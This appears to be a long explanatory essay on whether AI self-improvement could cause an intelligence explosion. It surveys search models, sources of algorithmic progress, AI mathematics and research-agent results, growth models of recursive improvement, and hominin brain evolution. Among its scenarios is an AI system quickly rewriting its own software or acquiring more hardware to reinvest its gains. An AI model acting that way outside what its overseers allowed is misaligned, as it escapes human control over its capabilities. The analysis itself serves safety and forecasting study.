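A blind search finds about 7.5 records in a thousand trials and 14.4 in a million, so making it a thousand times faster adds only about seven. Moravec's factor of ten million would add 16. After any number of trials, it takes that many again to have an even chance of a new record, so the typical wait doubles each time.

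This formula holds for any pool of designs in which quality varies continuously, but it doesn't show how large the improvements are. That depends on how common extremely good designs are. The economist Samuel Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research as repeated draws and worked out what happens if quality has a Pareto tail:

probability that quality exceeds *x* = *x*^(−*a*)

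best of *n* draws ≈ *n*^(1/*a*)

A larger exponent *a* means that very good designs are rarer. If *a* is 4, a thousand times as many trials make the best design 5.6 times as good, and doubling its quality takes 16 times as many trials. Other kinds of pool give very different results:

| How quality is distributed | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1.001 |
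| Bell curve (standard deviations above average) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Exponential tail | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Pareto tail, *a* = 4 | 5.6 | 32 | 5.6 |
| Pareto tail, *a* = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Every row has the same number of records. Kortum used his model to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers grew. This happens if each new record takes more trials than the last.

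Yudkowsky describes, but rejects, a similar argument for an "intelligence fizzle". If good designs are scattered through an exponentially large space, an effort of *w* returns only log(*w*). Reinvesting the result gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). With an effort of a million and natural logarithms, the first return is 13.8 and reinvestment raises it by about 0.00001. An explosion would be impossible under those conditions, however fast the machine ran.

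Kruel's conclusion therefore follows if machine designs resemble the upper rows of the table and the search is blind. Nobody knows which row describes the possible designs for a mind. We can say more about whether the search has to be blind.

### Short steps and long jumps

A small change to a good design usually produces another fairly good one, so designs are not really independent draws. In *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, Stuart Kauffman, José Lobo and William Macready (2000) found that a firm with a poor or average technology should look for a better one far from its current one, and should search closer as its technology improves.

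In a simple model, the advantage shifts from long jumps to short steps as the design improves. Suppose the quality of designs follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations above the average. A long jump leads to an unrelated design, and a short step leads to a neighbour whose quality has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the current design. If the designer discards changes for the worse, a long jump from an average design gains 0.40 per trial on average and a short step gains 0.12. From a design three standard deviations above average, a long jump gains 0.0004 and a short step gains 0.06, more than 160 times as much.

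Short steps eventually lead to a local peak, where no small change helps. Natural selection can rarely leave such a peak. A designer can jump away from it, but a blind jump will almost always land somewhere worse. This case supports Kruel's view best. He listed "jumping fitness gaps" among the merits of design, but the calculation suggests that it helps little when the designer has no idea where to land.

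### How guidance changes the draws

Designers usually have some idea of which designs might work. Theory can rule out whole classes of designs, analogy can suggest where to start, and partial tests can show that a design is promising before it works. These change which designs people try, and they can help far more than extra attempts.

Suppose theory raises the average quality of a long jump by two standard deviations. If the current best design is three standard deviations above the old average, a guided jump beats it 16% of the time and a blind one 0.13% of the time, so guidance helps as much as making 118 times as many blind jumps. If the best design is five standard deviations above the old average, the same guidance helps as much as making about 4,700 times as many. As the best design improves, an explosion would therefore depend more on the quality of the proposals and less on their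 number.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated partial tests with a safe that has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries whole combinations needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500. Natural selection also benefits from such partial feedback, but only an engineer can build a test for a part that is useless by itself.

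Real discoveries often combine guidance with blind trial. In the early twentieth century, chemists knew from thermodynamics that high pressure would help them make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, but they could not work out from it which catalyst to use. Theory had narrowed the problem enough that Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at the German company BASF could solve it by trial and error, testing about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 experiments before they had a good catalyst.

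Campbell could answer that thermodynamics came from earlier blind trials. Perhaps it did, but the designer's search advantage depends only on knowing it now. Likewise, AI systems that do research would need luck only for questions that published science hasn't answered.

### Where AI's algorithmic progress came from

The history of AI offers some evidence on how much progress depends on discoveries. Researchers have estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which changes were responsible.

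Researchers trained small networks, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the network then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than a third of the computation, a factor of less than 1.5. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together made the network only 8 times more efficient than the older type, not the 22 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

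The large gain came from replacing that older type. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one word at a time. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. Its lead over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10²² FLOP:

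| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes measured | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,400-fold | 100% |

The study concludes that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth, with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement. This supports Kruel's belief that discoveries matter most, but the figures are less certain than they look. The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. If small improvements account for that whole gap, the transformer's share drops to 59%. The study did not test better training data and leaves out everything after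 2023, including the training of models to reason at length.

A single discovery can look like steady progress, so earlier evidence of smooth improvement does not rule one out. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the AI researcher Katja Grace compared several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that improvements tend to be incremental and form a fairly smooth curve. But the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with computation, and developers used more computation every year, so one invention from 2017 could look like steady progress for years afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of one type would seem to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against the LSTM, but would show no gain when measured against an ordinary transformer.

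*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible reason for this pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were adding computing power and looked for algorithms that could use it. With a fixed supply of computation, they might have looked for other kinds and found them. If so, past progress is weaker evidence about what automated researchers could discover without more hardware.

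The Google researchers who developed the transformer also had good reasons to try it. Its central mechanism, attention, had been used in machine translation since 2014, as an addition to networks that read one word at a time. The researchers kept attention and removed the rest, partly because computer chips could then process all the words in parallel. They couldn't have known how much this would help at the scale of 2023.

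This uncertainty weakens the small training runs that AI researchers rely on as partial tests. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern transformer's lead was only eightfold on an easy target and 29-fold on a harder one. They warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Small training runs would miss those algorithms, no matter how many copies of an AI researcher conducted them.

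### AI systems as discoverers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines evolution with design. It keeps a population of computer programs, has a language model propose changes to them, and scores the results automatically. These mutations are guided because the model has learnt from human code which changes make sense. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while a method from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

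However, people had to supply the score that AlphaEvolve improved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) places it among the many systems that improve a measure fixed in advance. Such systems can find surprising methods, but someone must already know what counts as success.

OpenAI's mathematical results test this on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced results from an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant, as 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are claimed as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems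 posed. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

Many of the proofs still lack independent confirmation. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a sign error in one paper, on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)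 still gave the same figures for formal proofs and withdrawals. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean check also verifies only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the intended one. In September, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code does not match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

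That result took far more search than the average one. About 10,000 agents worked on it for less than four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. If all of them ran for the 88 hours that OpenAI reports, that is equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

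Even if nearly all the results hold up, they answer only part of Kruel's argument. Most open problems in mathematics are known unknowns, meaning that somebody has stated the question and a correct proof is recognisable once it exists. Finding the proof may still require an idea that nobody could have specified, so the results are evidence against the claim that machines can't reach such ideas. They are weaker evidence that a machine can find a valuable question. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because these were very specific or contradicted what experts believed, but OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked whether it had.

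A later result shows how uneven progress can be within one problem. Yang-Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and a well-known prize problem has two parts, proving that the theory is mathematically sound and proving that it allows no massless particles. OpenAI claimed the first part in October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, though its members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. The proof extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the second part and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

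If Witten is right, this is the difference Kruel had in mind. AI can replace ten Balabans when a known method requires enormous work, but that doesn't tell us how soon it will find a method for a problem that has none. But Witten's guess is only one expert's view, and many mathematicians would have given equally cautious guesses about other problems on OpenAI's list.

OpenAI's October claims also bear on a separate objection from one of Kruel's readers, who argued that self-improvement involves tasks, such as laying out circuits, that belong to a family of problems believed to need exponentially growing amounts of computation. OpenAI says its model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a precise version of this belief for one problem in the family. If the disproof is correct, a faster method exists in theory, but it may still be far too slow to use. The reader had already noted a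 more practical answer to the objection, that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones.

### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research directly, on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. An AI agent received each paper's research question, but not its methods or findings, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work, acting as conference reviewers.

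Both authors rejected it, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

In Campbell's terms, the agents were better at variation than at selection. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But they tested the most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

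More attempts of this sort would not help much, because if an agent discards the good idea after a weak test, a thousand copies with the same habits will probably discard it too. Agents would need better judgement about which results to trust. Developers might be able to train this judgement, since the automated reviewers in the agents' self-reviews never recommended accepting the drafts. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether those reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

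Two papers are a very small sample, and the human authors knew that a machine had written what they were grading. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar failures, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model or its software. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. They also note that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, AI could speed it up greatly before becoming good at open-ended research.

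### Choosing among unknown possibilities

Kruel treated unknown unknowns as a reason to expect less from intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks they should raise our expectations, because an intelligent agent can look for good surprises and avoid bad ones. Suppose an unexplored approach is equally likely to gain 10 units or lose 10. An agent that has to adopt it untested gains nothing on average, while one that can test it first and reject it if it fails gains 5 on average. This gain grows if the possible outcomes are more extreme.

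The advantage disappears if the test costs more than 5 or doesn't distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. Kruel's concern about costs is therefore a fair reply to Yudkowsky, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment struggled with this kind of test. The argument also assumes that the agent knows there is something to test. It applies best to approaches that someone has thought of but nobody has evaluated, and only indirectly to those nobody has thought of.

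Yudkowsky himself notes that new knowledge can also reveal restrictions, as when physicists learnt that nothing travels faster than light. He also worries that an appeal to unknown possibilities seems impossible to defeat, in which case it would be just as persuasive in a world that had none. He says his case for an intelligence explosion is meant to succeed without this appeal.

Yudkowsky's other reply, which does not depend on surprises, is that an AI system could fall between natural selection and human engineers. Such a system would make many more attempts than a good computer scientist, though with less insight, and far fewer but much better attempts than evolution. His median guess is that starting an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved evolutionary algorithm, but significantly less than a fast machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann working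 on many lines of research at once.

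## When an advantage feeds on itself: the threshold for an explosion

Yudkowsky describes an AI system that has less insight than a human scientist but makes far more attempts. Such a system would start an explosion only if each improvement made it sufficiently better at finding the next. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the designer of the first.

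Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might lead to an increase of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. No machine would then ever be more than about 21% better than the original designer.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but he expects a 10% increase to produce an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among people can have huge effects. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, which an average person could not have done. This is weak evidence because it doesn't show how much better the computer would have been if Turing had been 10% more able.

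In his later reply to critics, Chalmers reports a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, according to which a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the limits of pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who expects an explosion in AI but not in teaching has to show that the returns differ.

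### The reactor's k

Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, so *n* generations multiply the number of neutrons by *k*^*n*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, or about every 1,160 generations. In a nuclear explosion, *k* might be about 2.3, so the number of neutrons would more than double in each generation.

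The length of a generation matters too. The number of neutrons in the Chicago reactor grew slowly because growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor for three possible futures:

- **Below 1:** Each gain pays for less than the next one costs. This includes the "intelligence fizzle", where doubling an effort of a million raises the logarithmic return by only 5%. Millions of machine von Neumanns would accomplish little more than one.
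- **Just above 1:** AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth gradually becomes faster. Hanson has predicted that such an economy could double in between a month and a year.
- **Far above 1:** An AI system reinvests its gains within a short time by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

The metaphor is too simple to calculate with, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. A usable model has to compare the growth in research ability with the growth in difficulty.

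### A model of the feedback

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Let *S* be software efficiency, the ability obtained from a fixed amount of computation, and let *g* be its growth rate. A standard model from the economics of innovation then gives:

*g* = *c* × (*MS*)^*p* × *S*^(−*b*)

- *MS* is the amount of research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *M* is a fixed multiplier that covers everything else, such as the number of chips and how good each AI researcher is at the start.
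- *p* measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If *p* is 0.7, twice as much labour makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
- *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given amount of labour can achieve.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.

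In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same model. They point out that labour clearly grows in proportion to *S* when software becomes cheaper to run. But when software becomes more capable, they call this assumption "potentially questionable", because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

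Collecting the powers of *S* gives

*g* = *c* × *M*^*p* × *S*^(*p* − *b*)

so growth speeds up as software improves if *p* is greater than *b*. The returns parameter is the ratio of the two:

*r* = *p*/*b*

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.4, for example, twice as much research produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency. On fixed chips, research labour also doubles 1.4 times, so it grows by more than was needed to produce the improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the same condition through the growth rate, which changes by *r* − 1 per cent with each additional 1% of cumulative research. When *r* is 1.4 the growth rate rises by 0.4%, and when *r* is 0.7 it falls by 0.3%.

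*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the same three cases. Progress fizzles out if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Full automation of AI research therefore does not guarantee acceleration, contrary to what Good assumed. *r* and Yudkowsky's *k* are on different scales. A steadily growing economy has a *k* slightly above 1 but an *r* of exactly 1, because its growth rate stays the same.

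A fixed search advantage, however large, can't make progress accelerate, because *M* affects the growth rate but not *r*. A designer with a thousand times as much labour makes faster progress, but whether that progress accelerates still depends only on *p* and *b*. Natural selection is the extreme case. Animals' intelligence doesn't improve the search, so *r* is effectively zero, and it would still be zero if selection ran a million times faster.

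*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a reproduction number that works like *k*. This number is the boost that a gain in ability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the model above, it equals *r*. Burtsev concludes that fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification, because people can also achieve it by adding staff and chips. A self-amplifying process can also start too slowly for anyone to notice.

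### Running away and dying away

The growth rate *g* is the rate of change of *S* divided by *S*. If *S*₀ and *g*₀ are the values at the start, then integrating the equation gives

(*S*/*S*₀)^(*b* − *p*) = 1 + (*b* − *p*) *g*₀*t*

When *r* is below 1, *b* is greater than *p* and the solution is

*S*/*S*₀ = (1 + (*b* − *p*) *g*₀*t*)^(1/(*b* − *p*))

Efficiency keeps rising, but at an ever slower percentage rate. When *r* is above 1, the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks to zero and *S* becomes infinite at the time

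*t* = 1/((*p* − *b*) *g*₀)

This happens because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Chalmers quotes a 1996 schedule by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. In the model, this schedule requires *p* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means that no effort is lost to parallel work and ideas never get harder to find.

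No real quantity becomes infinite, so the calculated date of a runaway is best read as the latest time by which something outside the formula must have slowed progress. Chan and colleagues note that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. They also warn that economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

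### From a threefold year

If software efficiency tripled every year while people did the research, its growth rate was ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. If AI researchers then take over and at first make progress 30 times as fast, *g*₀ is about 33. With *p* at 0.7, this speed-up requires about 130 times as much research labour as before. Leading developers employ only thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of one such company could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

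If *b* is 1, *r* is 0.7 and the feedback is below the threshold. After a year, efficiency has risen by a factor of

(1 + 0.3 × 33)^(1/0.3) ≈ 2,900

At the old rate this would have taken more than seven years. The first month brings almost two years' worth of progress at that rate, but the last month brings only about three months' worth. By the end of the year, research is less than three times as fast as it was when people did it, and the second year adds only about two more years' worth of progress. The feedback still helps, because efficiency would have risen only 34-fold in the first year if research labour had stayed at its initial level.

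If *b* is 0.5 instead, *r* is 1.4. The first doubling takes about a week, each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, and the runaway comes after

1/(0.2 × 33) ≈ 0.15 years

which is about eight weeks.

A threefold speed-up needs only about five times as much labour. With an *r* of 0.7, it produces a tenfold improvement in the first year, equal to two years of progress at the earlier pace. With an *r* of 1.4, the runaway comes after 18 months. The table also shows how long it takes to use up a headroom of 10² or 10⁶ if progress follows the formula up to the limit.

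| Initial speed-up | *r* | First year, if no limit intervenes | Time to use up 10² | Time to use up 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 | 2,900-fold | 4 months | 6 years |
| 30 | 1.4 | runaway after 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 0.7 | 10-fold | 3 years | 63 years |
| 3 | 1.4 | 220-fold | 11 months | 17 months |

At the old rate, a hundredfold improvement would take about four years and a millionfold improvement almost 13. If there is room for only a hundredfold improvement, a thirtyfold speed-up produces years of progress within months whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.4. If there is room for a millionfold improvement, it takes either seven weeks or six years, depending on *r*.

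So a large enough initial speed-up can bring years of progress within months even if *r* isn't above 1. In the example with an *r* of 0.7, the first three months bring as much progress as almost four years at the earlier pace. How far past the human level this takes the machines depends on how much ability the extra efficiency adds, which the formula doesn't cover.

Despite the speed-up, 63 years is longer than the same progress would have taken at the old pace, because the old pace depended on companies adding people and chips every year, while the model keeps the chips fixed. Companies would probably keep adding chips, so the table understates how fast progress would be after the feedback weakens.

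### Limits that arrive gradually

Software improvement would probably slow gradually as it approached a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. This is a guess about the shape of the decline, but it changes the result considerably.

A headroom of a million is about 20 doublings. If *r* starts at 1.4, it drops below 1 after six of them. With the thirtyfold speed-up, progress peaks at that point at about 50 times the old pace, less than twice as fast as at the start. The first thousandfold improvement takes eight weeks. A 130,000-fold improvement, which would have taken almost 11 years at the old pace, takes nine months, and after that progress becomes very slow. Progress is still fast during those nine months, but it no longer runs away, and most of the speed comes from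 the initial thirtyfold speed-up. Acceleration contributes more when the headroom is much larger, because *r* then stays above 1 for more doublings.

### Waiting for the next generation

The model also assumes that an improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, developers may have to train a new system first, which takes about three months for the largest ones. If better AI researchers take over only once every three months, then with a thirtyfold speed-up and an *r* of 1.4, software improves 26-fold in the first three months, 80-fold in the next three and 400-fold in the three after that. A millionfold improvement then takes about nine months instead of seven weeks. With an *r* of 0.7, software improves 480-fold in the first year instead of 2,900-fold.

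Burtsev shows that in this situation a small gain can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much research developers do. With a reproduction number of 1.4, an extra 1% of efficiency becomes at most 1.4% after one cycle and about 2% after two. Adding researchers can't raise this limit, but shorter cycles would let the gain grow faster. Developers can already improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch, so three months is not a firm minimum for a cycle.

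### When labour cannot replace experiments

More researchers speed up AI research only if they have chips for experiments. In the model, the number of chips is fixed, yet doubling the labour always raises the pace of research by the same percentage, even when each researcher has a millionth of the chips that a human researcher had.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the case where labour is a poor substitute for computation. Adding AI researchers then cannot raise research input above a fixed ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if *b* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. The paper describes this as fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

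Suppose the thirtyfold speed-up is already the ceiling and *b* is 0.5. Software then improves about 300-fold in the first year, equal to five years of progress at the earlier rate. In the second year it improves less than fourfold, so there is no runaway.

### How able the first system must be

None of this establishes how intelligent an AI system must be before the feedback starts. Yudkowsky argues that an explosion requires much less intelligence than Good's ultraintelligent machine would have. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it can't write a paper on computer science.

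He compares searches by how intelligent the searcher is and how many designs it tries. When he wrote in 2013, neither automated searches nor sixty years of work by human engineers had started an explosion. A new AI system crosses the frontier set by past searches if no earlier searcher has equaled or exceeded it on both measures.

Yudkowsky's median guess for the threshold lies between improved evolutionary algorithms and a fast machine version of von Neumann, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance. At the lower end, some improved algorithms are a hundred times faster than simple ones but would not come close to designing a spider's brain. At the upper end, if the machine von Neumann couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

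He thinks fairly modest intelligence might be enough because an AI system could use each improvement in its next search. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but did not use that species' intelligence to choose the next mutations.

But this helps only if the system is capable enough to improve its own design. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, doesn't start an explosion when someone runs it on itself repeatedly. In the growth model, *p* may be close to zero, and people have to make the improvements, until a system can do useful computer science. This makes the upper part of Yudkowsky's range seem more likely.

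Yudkowsky also applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not happened yet. After *n* trials without the event, its chance is 1/(*n* + 2) in the next trial and *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) over the next *m* trials. If AI researchers have crossed the frontier 20 times without an explosion, the rule gives a 4.5% chance that the next crossing starts one and a 49% chance that at least one of the next 20 does. Yudkowsky doesn't give these numbers and uses the rule only to argue that the chance is well under 50% for the next crossing and much higher over several decades.

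The rule is a poor guide here because it assumes that a crossing can start an explosion. Suppose we begin with a 50% chance that no crossing ever could. After 20 uneventful crossings, the chance that any of the next 20 starts an explosion is then 2.2%, compared with 49% under the rule. With 200 past crossings and 200 future ones, it is about 0.25%. Kruel's 1% lies between these two estimates, and nobody can say how many crossings there have been. The rule also treats every crossing alike, although a system that can do AI research is much more likely to start an explosion than an algorithm that designs radio antennas.

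### Software, chips and factories

So far we have treated the number and quality of chips as fixed, but AI systems could increase both. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three explosions by how much of AI development the feedback loop includes. In a software explosion, AI systems improve only software. In an AI-technology explosion, they also do the research and design for better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also produce the chips, including mining the materials and building the factories.

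| Explosion | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months, to train a new system | about 50% | 13 |
| AI-technology | many months, to put new designs into production | about 75% | 6 more |
| Full-stack | years, to build new factories | about 90% | 5 more on Earth |

The figures for room are rough estimates of how far each kind of improvement could raise the effective computation available for AI. Using all the sun's energy from space would add nine orders of magnitude to the last row. Each chance is the authors' judgement and leaves aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

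Acceleration becomes more likely as AI automates more because the feedbacks reinforce each other. Suppose that doubling research labour eventually leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither alone would be enough for acceleration, but better software and better chips multiply the number of AI researchers that can run, so together they provide 1.2 doublings of labour for each initial doubling.

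Burtsev finds that the same can happen between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 alone, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements. The number for the pair is 1.1, so progress in the industry can amplify itself even though neither company's progress could do so alone. Measuring *r* within one company could therefore miss part of the feedback.

Davidson and colleagues argue that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. That puts *r* for chip production at about 1 before any improvement in the robots' design, and better designs raise it further. Scarce materials could lower it, although according to their report, innovation has more than compensated for scarcity in the past.

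Progress that is likely to accelerate may still be slow. If the first doubling of robots and factories took five years, and *p* exceeded *b* by 0.2, the runaway would come after about 39 years. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect a software explosion to be the most sudden of the three, although they consider it the least likely to accelerate.

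## What the evolution of the human brain says about returns

Whether progress in AI accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Nobody can measure this for minds beyond the human level, but fossils provide a long record of brains improving up to that level. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection did not need more and more time for each gain in intelligence. If he is right, there is no obvious reason to expect the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level.

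### The fossil record

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Brains don't fossilise, so anthropologists measure the space inside the skull. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages:

| Species | When it lived | Average brain volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
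| *Homo habilis* | about 2 to 1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | about 1.6 to 1.5 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 to 0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, last ice age | before about 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

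A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 millilitres. The earliest fossil that may be a hominin, from about seven million years ago, had a brain of about 365 millilitres. Hominin brains became four times as large, and have shrunk by about 11% since the last ice age.

The growth was uneven. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined measurements of 233 fossils from 14 studies and found four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The average rate was 52% per million years, but most of the growth happened in little more than a third of the period.

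*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found accelerating growth instead. Method may explain part of the difference, since Gingerich shows that the same fossils suggest stasis over short intervals and steady growth over long ones. Apart from the recent shrinkage, none of these studies finds that growth tapered off as brains got larger.

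Researchers also disagree about whether brains grew mostly within species or when new species appeared. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases happened when new species appeared, and they suspect that competition between species was the cause. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed the whole record statistically and found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual species, and did so faster in more recent lineages. They report that the remaining differences between species follow body mass, not time. If they are right, the growth came from mutations spreading through populations, which is the process Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

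### Yudkowsky's inference

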